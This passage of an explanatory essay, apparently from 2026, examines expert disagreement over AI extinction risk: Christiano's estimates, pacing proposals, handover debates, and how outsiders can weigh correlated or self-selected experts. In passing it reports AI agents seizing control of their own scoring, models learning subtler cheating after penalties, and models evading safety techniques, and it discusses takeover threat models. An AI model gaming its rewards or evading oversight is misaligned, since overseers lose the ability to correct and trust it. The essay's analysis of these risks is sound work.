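Mowshowitz thinks many people disagree largely over whether an incident like this could escalate. Agents that had seized control of their own scoring might next take over the whole company to protect that control, and then go further. They might also collect their reward and stop, or people might notice in time. More data about the July attack can't show which of these would happen, because OpenAI's agents were not capable enough to get that far.

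Later systems could provide better evidence. Christiano says that models trained with penalties for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If known kinds of cheating decline while investigators keep finding subtler ones, that would support his view. If each new generation cheats less after such training and outside investigators find no hidden cheating, that would support LeCun's confidence that problems can be fixed gradually.

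### Agreeing to "pace" AI

During the same months, people who had disagreed for years signed or endorsed similar warnings. In their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees asked the US to support an international effort, but some readers took this as a stronger demand. Kommersant's *Советник правительства США* describes the letter as a call to slow AI down by law. Some of the signatories may want that, but the letter did not go that far.

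In September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access to private information, that the companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would also accept such evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

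On 28 September, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper through a University of Cambridge programme. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Meta. Stan reports that they warned of an intelligence explosion that could compress years of progress into months or less. They feared that AI might advance faster than society can adapt, that people might lose control of it, and that it might weaken the checks on powerful people. They wrote that, at the extreme, loss of control could lead to human extinction.

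Their evidence came partly from the companies' own records. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August. The paper also mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

This agreement is more useful than the one-sentence statement of 2023 in one respect, because the researchers named a process that could cause the disaster and cited measurements of how far it had gone, so readers can check whether those measurements keep rising. But they agreed mainly that an explosion could happen and that governments should prepare, and people can accept both while disagreeing widely about how likely an explosion is. They also wrote in a personal capacity, so the signatures of OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark did not commit either company to anything.

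People can also agree on the word "pace" and disagree about what to do. They may want only better measurements, a slower race, or a complete stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in the same month as the essay and the joint paper. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants companies to pause progress in AI algorithms until their security and alignment methods can cope with it. Christiano puts security early because someone could steal a dangerous model from a company that paused after building it. The company would then be racing against a thief with the same model and fewer scruples. Mowshowitz shares the worry about theft but thinks people fear ordinary competition from rivals far too much.

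Some of the promises had led to action by early December. METR had spent weeks inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluator (Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*). Amodei had written a second essay, with a five-part proposal for legislation. OpenAI had also published the "perplexity" of its basic models over time and suggested using it to help pace development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A score of 8 means the model is as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but using it to limit the pace of development would also require someone to decide how fast is too fast and make every company comply. The companies have not agreed on a limit or on how to enforce one.

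### Fifteen percent and a coin flip

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation on 9 September 2026. That day he wrote that he would put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Two months later, in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto, he said the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) mentions both figures in one short article, and a reader who remembers only the numbers could easily conclude that his estimate had more than tripled.

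The 15 percent is his overall estimate, which includes the chance that companies or governments slow down, while the coin flip assumes that nobody does. In the same lecture he said he hoped the real probability was much lower because people would not develop AI as fast as possible, but he still called the risk exceptionally high after allowing for realistic government action.

Suppose, for comparison, that the coin flip covers the same three years. Let f be the chance that companies go as fast as they can, and s the risk if they don't. The overall estimate is then:

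0.5f + (1 − f)s = 15%

If the risk without full speed is 5 percent, f is about 22 percent. If it is 10 percent, f is 12.5 percent. Even with no risk without full speed, f would be at most 30 percent. So one person can hold both views if they think reckless development is possible but unlikely. He also didn't give a date for the coin flip. If it covers more than three years, the two figures are even easier to reconcile.

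Christiano had already given both kinds of figure in a 2023 interview. He put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20 percent, and the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at up to 50–50 (Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023)). Fortune put the lower figure in its headline. A newspaper that quoted the lower figure in 2023 and the 50–50 figure in 2026 could have reported a dramatic change, even though he had given both in the same interview.

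His other November estimates differ too:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | Everything considered | 4% |
| September | The same | 3 years | Everything considered | 15% |
| November | AI takeover | Not stated | AI built as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November | Loss of control | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
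| November | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | Nobody slows down | About 33% |
| November | Misaligned AI stops people living normally | 1 year | None stated | Perhaps 20% |

The 20 percent figure reported in Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) includes people whose lives are disrupted by collateral damage, so it should be higher than his estimate for loss of control alone.

The one-year figures look like the best evidence of a real change, but they don't establish that his estimate rose. He gave 4 percent in September and something nearer 10 than 1 in November. If he meant nearer on an ordinary scale, the November figure was above 5.5 percent, which is an increase. People who think about small risks often compare them by ratio, though, and then the figure need only have been above about 3.2 percent, so it could still have been 4. The November estimate also covered a year that began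 two months later. That shift alone would raise 4 percent to only about 4.3, since his September figures imply a risk of about 6 percent a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely.

His November figures are at least consistent with each other. If development at full speed has a one-in-three chance of producing superintelligence within a year, and humans would then have a 50 percent chance of keeping control, the risk of losing control that year is about 17 percent. He told Patel that without serious precautions the risk would be "significantly more than" 10 percent.

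Christiano has come to expect faster AI progress. In his second lecture, he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at around two thirds, up from 50 percent two months earlier, Infobae reports. He gave Patel two reasons for the change: AI's performance on research in mathematics and computer science, and METR's findings at Anthropic. He has also said that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. In 2023 he put the chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 at only 15 percent.

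This revision would raise his estimate of the danger by less than the headlines suggest. If all the risk came from worlds with sustained acceleration, and those worlds were no more dangerous than he thought in September, the three-year figure would rise from 15 to 20 percent. He has not published a new three-year figure, so nobody can check this calculation. He also says that none of these numbers is based on a model or a set of similar past cases, and that each is only an opinion.

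Listeners took a simpler message from the lectures. Hinton told reporters that Christiano was saying a takeover could happen within 18 months. Hinton said he found this terrifying and would pass it on to a group of government leaders that Friday. Christiano had spoken of a real risk within that time, but "could happen" might mean a 2 percent chance or a 50 percent chance. A leader would need to know the probability to decide how much economic growth to give up for a slowdown.

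### Handing over power

Most of these arguments are about people losing control of AI against their will, but a dispute in late November was about whether people might give it up on purpose. Critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power over to its AI systems, a position they called "handoverism", and Amodei replied at length on social media (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, did not accept the accusation. He thinks Anthropic has no plan for what happens after superintelligence, which he considers bad in itself.

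By early December many people had said they opposed a handover, and OpenAI had published a post about it that Mowshowitz praised. But he thought declaring opposition was the easy part. Christiano had pointed out in Toronto that refusing to use powerful AI is also risky when other companies and countries are using it. An army that waits for a person to approve every decision could lose to one that doesn't, and a company could lose its customers in the same way. A long series of sensible decisions could produce a handover that nobody chose.

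A handover could happen even if researchers solved alignment, so safety research alone can't answer the question it raises. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems being in control while nobody, including the president of the United States, could stop them. People who permanently gave power to AI systems would also be unable to stop them. He regards a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone survives, though people who care mainly about welfare may not mind.

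The disagreement also covers what AI systems might be owed. The Center for AI Safety published a paper proposing to "neutralise" AI systems so that nobody would have grounds to claim they deserve rights. Mowshowitz objected that this would damage the systems' abilities and alignment and set people and AI against each other. He thought anyone who didn't want powerful AI with a claim to rights should consider not building it. He said much the same about the handover, arguing that if nobody can say what people should do with even an aligned superintelligence, people should stop trying to make one.

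## What a non-specialist can infer from expert disagreement

Christiano calls his estimates opinions, and few of the people who hear them can check the technical work behind them. Those listeners still have to decide how far to believe him when LeCun, who is at least as eminent, puts the danger near zero. The philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed this problem in his 2001 article "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", which lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, the number of other experts on each side, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

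Goldman did not expect laypeople to learn much by evaluating the arguments, because experts rely on premises that only other experts can assess. A listener can notice whether one side answers the other's objections, but a skilled debater may do that and still be wrong. The arguments about AI are easier for laypeople to assess than those in most expert disputes. Russell's coffee robot example requires no specialist knowledge, and the example of networks learning to add shows why a count of possible schemers proves little by itself. Such checks mostly help laypeople reject bad arguments, but neither laypeople nor experts can establish whether engineers will fix each fault before it becomes catastrophic.

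Credentials give a non-specialist little help in deciding which side is right. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, but of the three only LeCun is calm about the risks of AI. They won it for work on neural networks, while much of the dispute is about how companies and governments will behave. Their disagreement does show that neither fear nor calm comes only from people who don't understand AI. Experts on both sides also have interests that could bias them, so knowing those interests helps mainly when someone speaks against their own.

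Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today, such as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Forecasts of extinction can never be usefully checked. On shorter-term forecasts, which can be checked, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, but it is unclear how much skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting human extinction.

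### Counting heads

A non-specialist can still count the experts on each side, but another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to his word, even if there are thousands of them.

Most experts are neither disciples nor strangers to each other, and statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. Let N people make estimates whose errors have the same variance, σ², and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The average of M fully independent people has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the N people are really worth:

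M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 100 experts with r = 0.3, M is 100/30.7, or about 3.

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The result never passes 1/r, however many people join. With r at 0.3, that limit is about 3.3, so adding 900 experts from the same circle to the first 100 barely raises it. Adding ten people whose errors are unrelated to those of the 100 nearly doubles the result, from 3.3 to about 6, even if those ten are as correlated among themselves as the 100 are.

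Nobody knows r for AI safety researchers, because measuring it would require knowing how wrong each of them is. There are only hints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) presents interviews with 17 experts from 2023 and early 2024. Under a LessWrong version of the results, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a commenter had the strong impression that the 17 were less independent of Open Philanthropy than the academics behind another paper. The commenter added that such ties vary greatly, since one researcher may get 5 percent of their funding from a donor, while another gets nearly all of it, works in the same office and has most of their friends there. An AI takeover was the most common disaster story among the 17, but some of them rejected its assumptions. So we can say little more than that r is above zero and below one.

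### Who enters the field, and who stays out

Even independent experts can mislead an outsider if their opinions affected their choice of career. Suppose 10,000 people hear the argument that AI could kill everyone, and 5 percent find it convincing. Of those 500, half (250) go into AI safety. Of the 9,500 who are not convinced, 0.5 percent (about 48) also go into it, perhaps because the technical problems are interesting. The field then has 298 members, and 84 percent of them find the argument convincing.

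That figure would be 84 percent whether the argument was right or wrong, as long as it convinced 5 percent of the people who heard it. Convinced people are 100 times as likely to enter the field, so the odds of finding one are 100 times higher there than among everyone who heard the argument. A better argument that convinced 20 percent of the 10,000 would raise the figure only to 96 percent. The quality of the argument affects the field's opinion much less than the public's, so an outsider can learn more from people who heard the argument before they had chosen a side. The closest available group is the researchers in the AI Impacts survey who had barely considered the subject. Their median estimate of the risk was 5 percent.

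Selection also makes informed sceptics rare. In the example, about 9,450 unconvinced people stay outside the field, and most of them probably never read about the subject again. Someone inside the field can therefore truthfully say that nearly everybody who has studied the argument for years accepts it, but people who rejected it had little reason to study it for that long.

Sceptics who study AI risk are also a selected group, because those who change their minds are no longer counted as sceptics. If 100 doubters look closely and 30 become alarmed, the remaining 70 are all people who were not persuaded by the evidence. A journalist who interviews those 70 will find that no informed sceptic has changed position, and would have found the same among the remaining 10 if 90 had become alarmed. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute chose its sceptics from people who had kept their risk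 estimates below 1 percent throughout a four-month tournament.

AI companies lose worried employees in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. If 300 of 1,000 engineers are alarmed and 100 of those resign, the alarmed share of the remaining staff falls from 30 to 22 percent, even though nobody has become less worried.

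### Should the experts agree with each other?

Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, which troubled Yudkowsky during his debate with Hanson, seems to imply that disputes like this one shouldn't last. It applies to two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and who each update by Bayes' rule on private evidence. If their new estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely), the estimates must be equal.

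A small example shows how this can happen even if neither person sees the other's evidence. Ines and Karl both start at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, that an AI system is dangerous. Ines runs a test and gets a result that is nine times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, which takes her to 50 percent. Karl runs a separate test and gets a result that is eleven times as likely if the system is safe, which takes him to 1 percent. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must have been. Combining the starting odds with both results gives 1/9 × 9 × 1/11 = 1/11, so both move to about 8 percent rather than to the midpoint of their estimates, 25.5 percent.

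If Ines instead starts at 50 percent and Karl at 1 percent, with no tests, their estimates reflect only their starting points, and neither has a reason to change theirs. Participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration were closer to this second case. They considered the same arguments but had arrived with different ideas about how quickly the world usually changes and how far to trust a long argument.

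Aumann's other assumptions also fail. Real experts don't apply Bayes' rule consistently, as they showed in the surveys by giving one date for all tasks and a much later one for all jobs. They often use the same word for different events when they estimate probabilities. The common knowledge assumption comes closest to holding because many experts publish their estimates, though Coxon says some sound calmer in the press than in private. Lasting disagreement therefore means that at least one assumption has failed, not that anyone is necessarily dishonest or stupid, and it is worth asking which assumption failed before taking a side.

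Philosophers have also asked how people who are not perfectly rational should respond to disagreement. They mostly discuss "epistemic peers", two people who have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. Adam Elga argues that peers should give each other's views equal weight. If Ines thought beforehand that she and Karl were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, a new disagreement gives her no reason to favour her own view.

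David Christensen defends a similar view with the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally accurate in the past, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident. He adds that neither may use the disputed sum as evidence that the other is bad at arithmetic, because that would let anyone dismiss any opponent. Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the quality of the reasoning. In his view, a friend who added correctly has better support for her answer than one who slipped, and she should weigh that support together with the fact that they disagree, which means she should sometimes hardly change her confidence.

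Elga limits his rule to peers. He argues that two people who disagree about abortion are usually not peers, because they also disagree about many connected questions, which gives each of them grounds for thinking the other unreliable on the whole subject. Yudkowsky and Christiano are in the same position, since they also disagreed about chimpanzees, AlphaGo and economic growth, so Elga's rule gives each of them little reason to change his view.

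Unlike the two friends, a non-specialist has not done the calculation, so they can follow Kelly's advice only where they can check the experts' reasoning. Otherwise they have to fall back on something like equal weight, and the result then depends on how the estimates are averaged. FRI's two groups ended with medians of 20 and 0.12 percent. The ordinary average is 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 percent.

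Averaging experts' estimates can also count the same opinion twice. Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 percent already allows for the views of people who disagree with him, so averaging it with LeCun's gives the sceptics extra weight. It would help if other experts also gave their estimates without this adjustment, as Hinton does.

In a 2013 article, Boaz Miller asked when agreement among experts is a sign that they know something, since they can also agree because of fashion, pressure or a shared mistake. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement when three conditions hold: the experts mean the same things and apply the same standards, several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and the experts have varied backgrounds and interests.

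The claim that AI will probably kill everyone does badly by this standard because people define the catastrophe differently, most of the evidence is theoretical argument, and many who hold the view belong to the same small community. The narrower claim that nobody can yet reliably make a very capable AI keep to the goals its makers intend does much better. Kokotajlo's group and its opponents Narayanan and Kapoor wrote jointly that alignment is unsolved, LeCun calls language models unsafe, and Anthropic told investors that its models had got better at evading some safety techniques. These people and Anthropic have little else in common, and the evidence comes from laboratory tests and real break-ins as well as theory.

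### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think outsiders should ignore the probabilities that experts give for AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable model, or personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that a trend line through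 them would give a very low risk of extinction, but only for today's AI.

Astronomers have a reliable model of asteroid impacts. They have recorded thousands of small ones, so they can work out how frequency falls as size increases. They can extend that pattern to impacts large enough to threaten everyone because the physics is the same at every size. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government policy.

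Forecasts of extinction can then rest only on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than other people's. They read the reasons that participants in FRI's 2022 tournament gave for their estimates and found speculation that anybody might offer.

A forecaster can usually answer this objection by pointing to a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no real track record could show whether a forecaster overestimates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. With a logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that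 the first is better. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take around a trillion.

They also suspect that the estimates lean high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring can also raise estimates. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million, the best report under standard scoring rules is the average, about 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. Cost-benefit analysis requires this same average, so a high number is not always a mistake.

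The usual reply is that people have to make decisions, and every decision implies some estimate. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, pointed out that uncertainty applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about extinction. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, so they treat high and low estimates differently. But that principle is about government and doesn't make low estimates more accurate.

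A doctoral student who commented on Marcus's newsletter suggested starting with the decision to be made. A probability matters only in whether it is above or below the point at which someone would act differently. For example, if we assign each of 8 billion lives an invented value of $1 million, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion.

| Precaution | Cost | Cut in the risk | Worth it if the risk is above |
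|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $100 billion | One tenth | 0.0125% |
| Ten-year halt to AI development | $50 trillion | One half | 1.25% |

The median estimates in FRI's tournament were 3 percent for the experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. Either figure justifies the research, so a reader wouldn't need to settle who is right before supporting it, but only the experts' figure justifies the halt. The third column is the weak point, since it is as much a guess as any p(doom). If a halt would raise the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, no p(doom) estimate could justify it.

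The practical disagreement is smaller than their title suggests. They favour policies that do some good across a wide range of estimates, which is close to supporting the research but not the halt. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats one of several valid things to worry about and said he was glad that people study them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm who claim no expertise in AI, recommends examining the paths to disaster instead of the probability estimates. This is good advice, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide which path deserves the most money, so it needs at least a rough idea of which is most likely.

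### Belief and plausibility

A percentage also doesn't show how much its author knows. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a laboratory can use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear a risk that nobody would accept from a plane or a drug. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, presented her higher figure of 15 percent as a sign of optimism.

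*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two measures to use alongside probability, called Belief and Plausibility. Lohn begins with an example in which you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From those, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Your Belief is 1/6 because only one side definitely has a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6 because the three hidden sides could have one too. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is your ignorance of those hidden sides.

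Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the ordinary probability is C/(C + N). These are four of his examples:

| C, N, I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
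| 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |
| 0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |

The experts in the top two rows would both tell a journalist "25 percent", although one claims to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing. The bottom two rows could describe FRI's concerned group and its sceptics at the start of their collaboration. If so, their probabilities differed by a factor of 250, but they agreed exactly on how strong the case for catastrophe is and differed only over the case against it. This is just a possibility, because nobody asked them. Lohn thinks their Beliefs probably differed too, based on the reasons they gave.

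His method has a problem when it combines experts' views. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe, and the rest of each view is ignorance. Their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32 percent, higher than either expert's own, and the Plausibility is 100 percent because neither has any evidence against catastrophe.

If one expert assigns 15 percent to catastrophe, the other assigns 20 percent, and both assign the rest to safety, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 percent and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent. The remaining 29 percent is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the Belief and Plausibility of catastrophe are both 3/71, or 4.2 percent. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3 percent and Plausibility is 32 percent. If both experts were only interpreting the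 same evidence, logarithmic pooling would give about 17 percent for both measures.

The same two statements can produce a Belief anywhere from 3 to 32 percent, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst picks. Lohn accepts this as an important shortcoming. Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume that the experts are independent. If ten people each have a Belief of 15 percent in a claim and no Belief in its opposite, their combined Belief is 80 percent. But if all ten got their Belief from the same essay, the combined figure should still be 15 percent.

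Another weakness of plausibility as a guide to policy is that it is near 100 percent for almost any disaster that nobody understands, so it can't help much in choosing between them. Lohn's practical advice is still sound despite these problems. He wants officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

### Twelve people on camera

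After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Palisade Research, which studies whether people can control advanced AI, published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss and gave the same estimate in a magazine essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk at 10 percent or more and called that ridiculously high. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* features the estimate prominently, and a reader could easily take the headline to mean the whole profession.

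The videos show that some people with direct experience of these companies fear extinction, and that at least one who still works there will say so under his own name. They also show people with similar fears acting on them differently. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. SMARTmania reports that Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other's cooperation, and that one of them could simply stop.

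The videos can't show how common such fears are. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and it has so far released 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. If the three companies had employed 5,000 technical staff over the years and only 2 percent of them put the risk at 10 percent or more, that would still be 100 people, and a well-connected non-profit could easily find 12 of them. It could do so just as easily if the share were 60 percent, so the videos should hardly change anyone's estimate of the share.

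The twelve are also not independent of one another. If the correlation between their opinions were 0.3, they would count as fewer than three independent opinions. Ladish, the only one of them from Anthropic, is also the executive director of Palisade, the organisation that interviewed him.

Mowshowitz points to a bias in the opposite direction. He says such interviews tend to feature former employees because companies discourage current ones from discussing the subject, mostly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. If he is right, readers can infer almost nothing about current Anthropic employees' views from their absence. He also takes the discouragement as evidence that the warnings aren't marketing for the companies, which is reasonable for statements by individual employees. The speakers may still benefit themselves. Big Technology's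 *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that criticising AI companies can lead to podcasts, book deals and jobs, though it adds that this doesn't make the warnings wrong. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to distrust what she said because a laboratory pays her.

The twelve can describe from their work how their companies test models and how colleagues talk about danger, but they have no special insight into what a superintelligence would do. Irving concedes this in his title. His coin toss could mean two different things in Lohn's terms, because C, N and I values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same 50 percent as values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. He would have strong evidence on both sides in the first case and almost none on either side in the second. An interviewer could have found out which he meant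 by asking Lohn's two extra questions.

### What an outsider can conclude

| Inference | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A substantial minority of AI researchers takes the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control seriously | Very strong | Four surveys found it, including among people who had barely considered the subject |
| Most of the people who warn about it mean what they say | Strong | Several gave up money or put their careers at risk |
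| Nobody can yet reliably make a very capable AI keep to its makers' goals | Strong | Opponents agree, and the evidence is of several kinds |
| Today's systems can't take control from humanity | Fairly strong | The 2026 International AI Safety Report reached this judgement, but it expires as systems improve |
| Neither side is keeping a decisive argument to itself | Fairly strong | Years of debate, some of it paid, have not produced one |
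| Cheap precautions are worth taking | Moderate | This holds for most published estimates, provided the precautions work |
| Most AI researchers expect a catastrophe | The evidence is against it | The typical survey answer was 5 or 10 percent |
| The risk is X percent | None | The estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, and nobody can test them |

The top row holds despite the surveys' low response rates. Roughly 760 researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 10 percent or more. They would be 4 percent of those invited even if no non-respondent agreed with them, and the true share is very probably higher. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the judgement about today's systems, but also notes that AI agents have recently begun to act in ways that resemble the feared behaviour.

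People easily move from the top of the table to the bottom. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey sees roughly a 10 percent chance that "this technology kills us all" if people keep building it. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and half of those who answered it gave 10 percent or less. Scher presented a rough measure of how worried researchers are as a measurement of the danger.

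Someone who needs a risk estimate to make a decision would do better to try the whole range, from a fraction of 1 percent to about 50 percent, and see where the decision changes. With the invented costs above, the research programme is worth paying for at every published median, while the case for the ten-year halt depends on whether the risk is nearer the superforecasters' estimate or the experts'.
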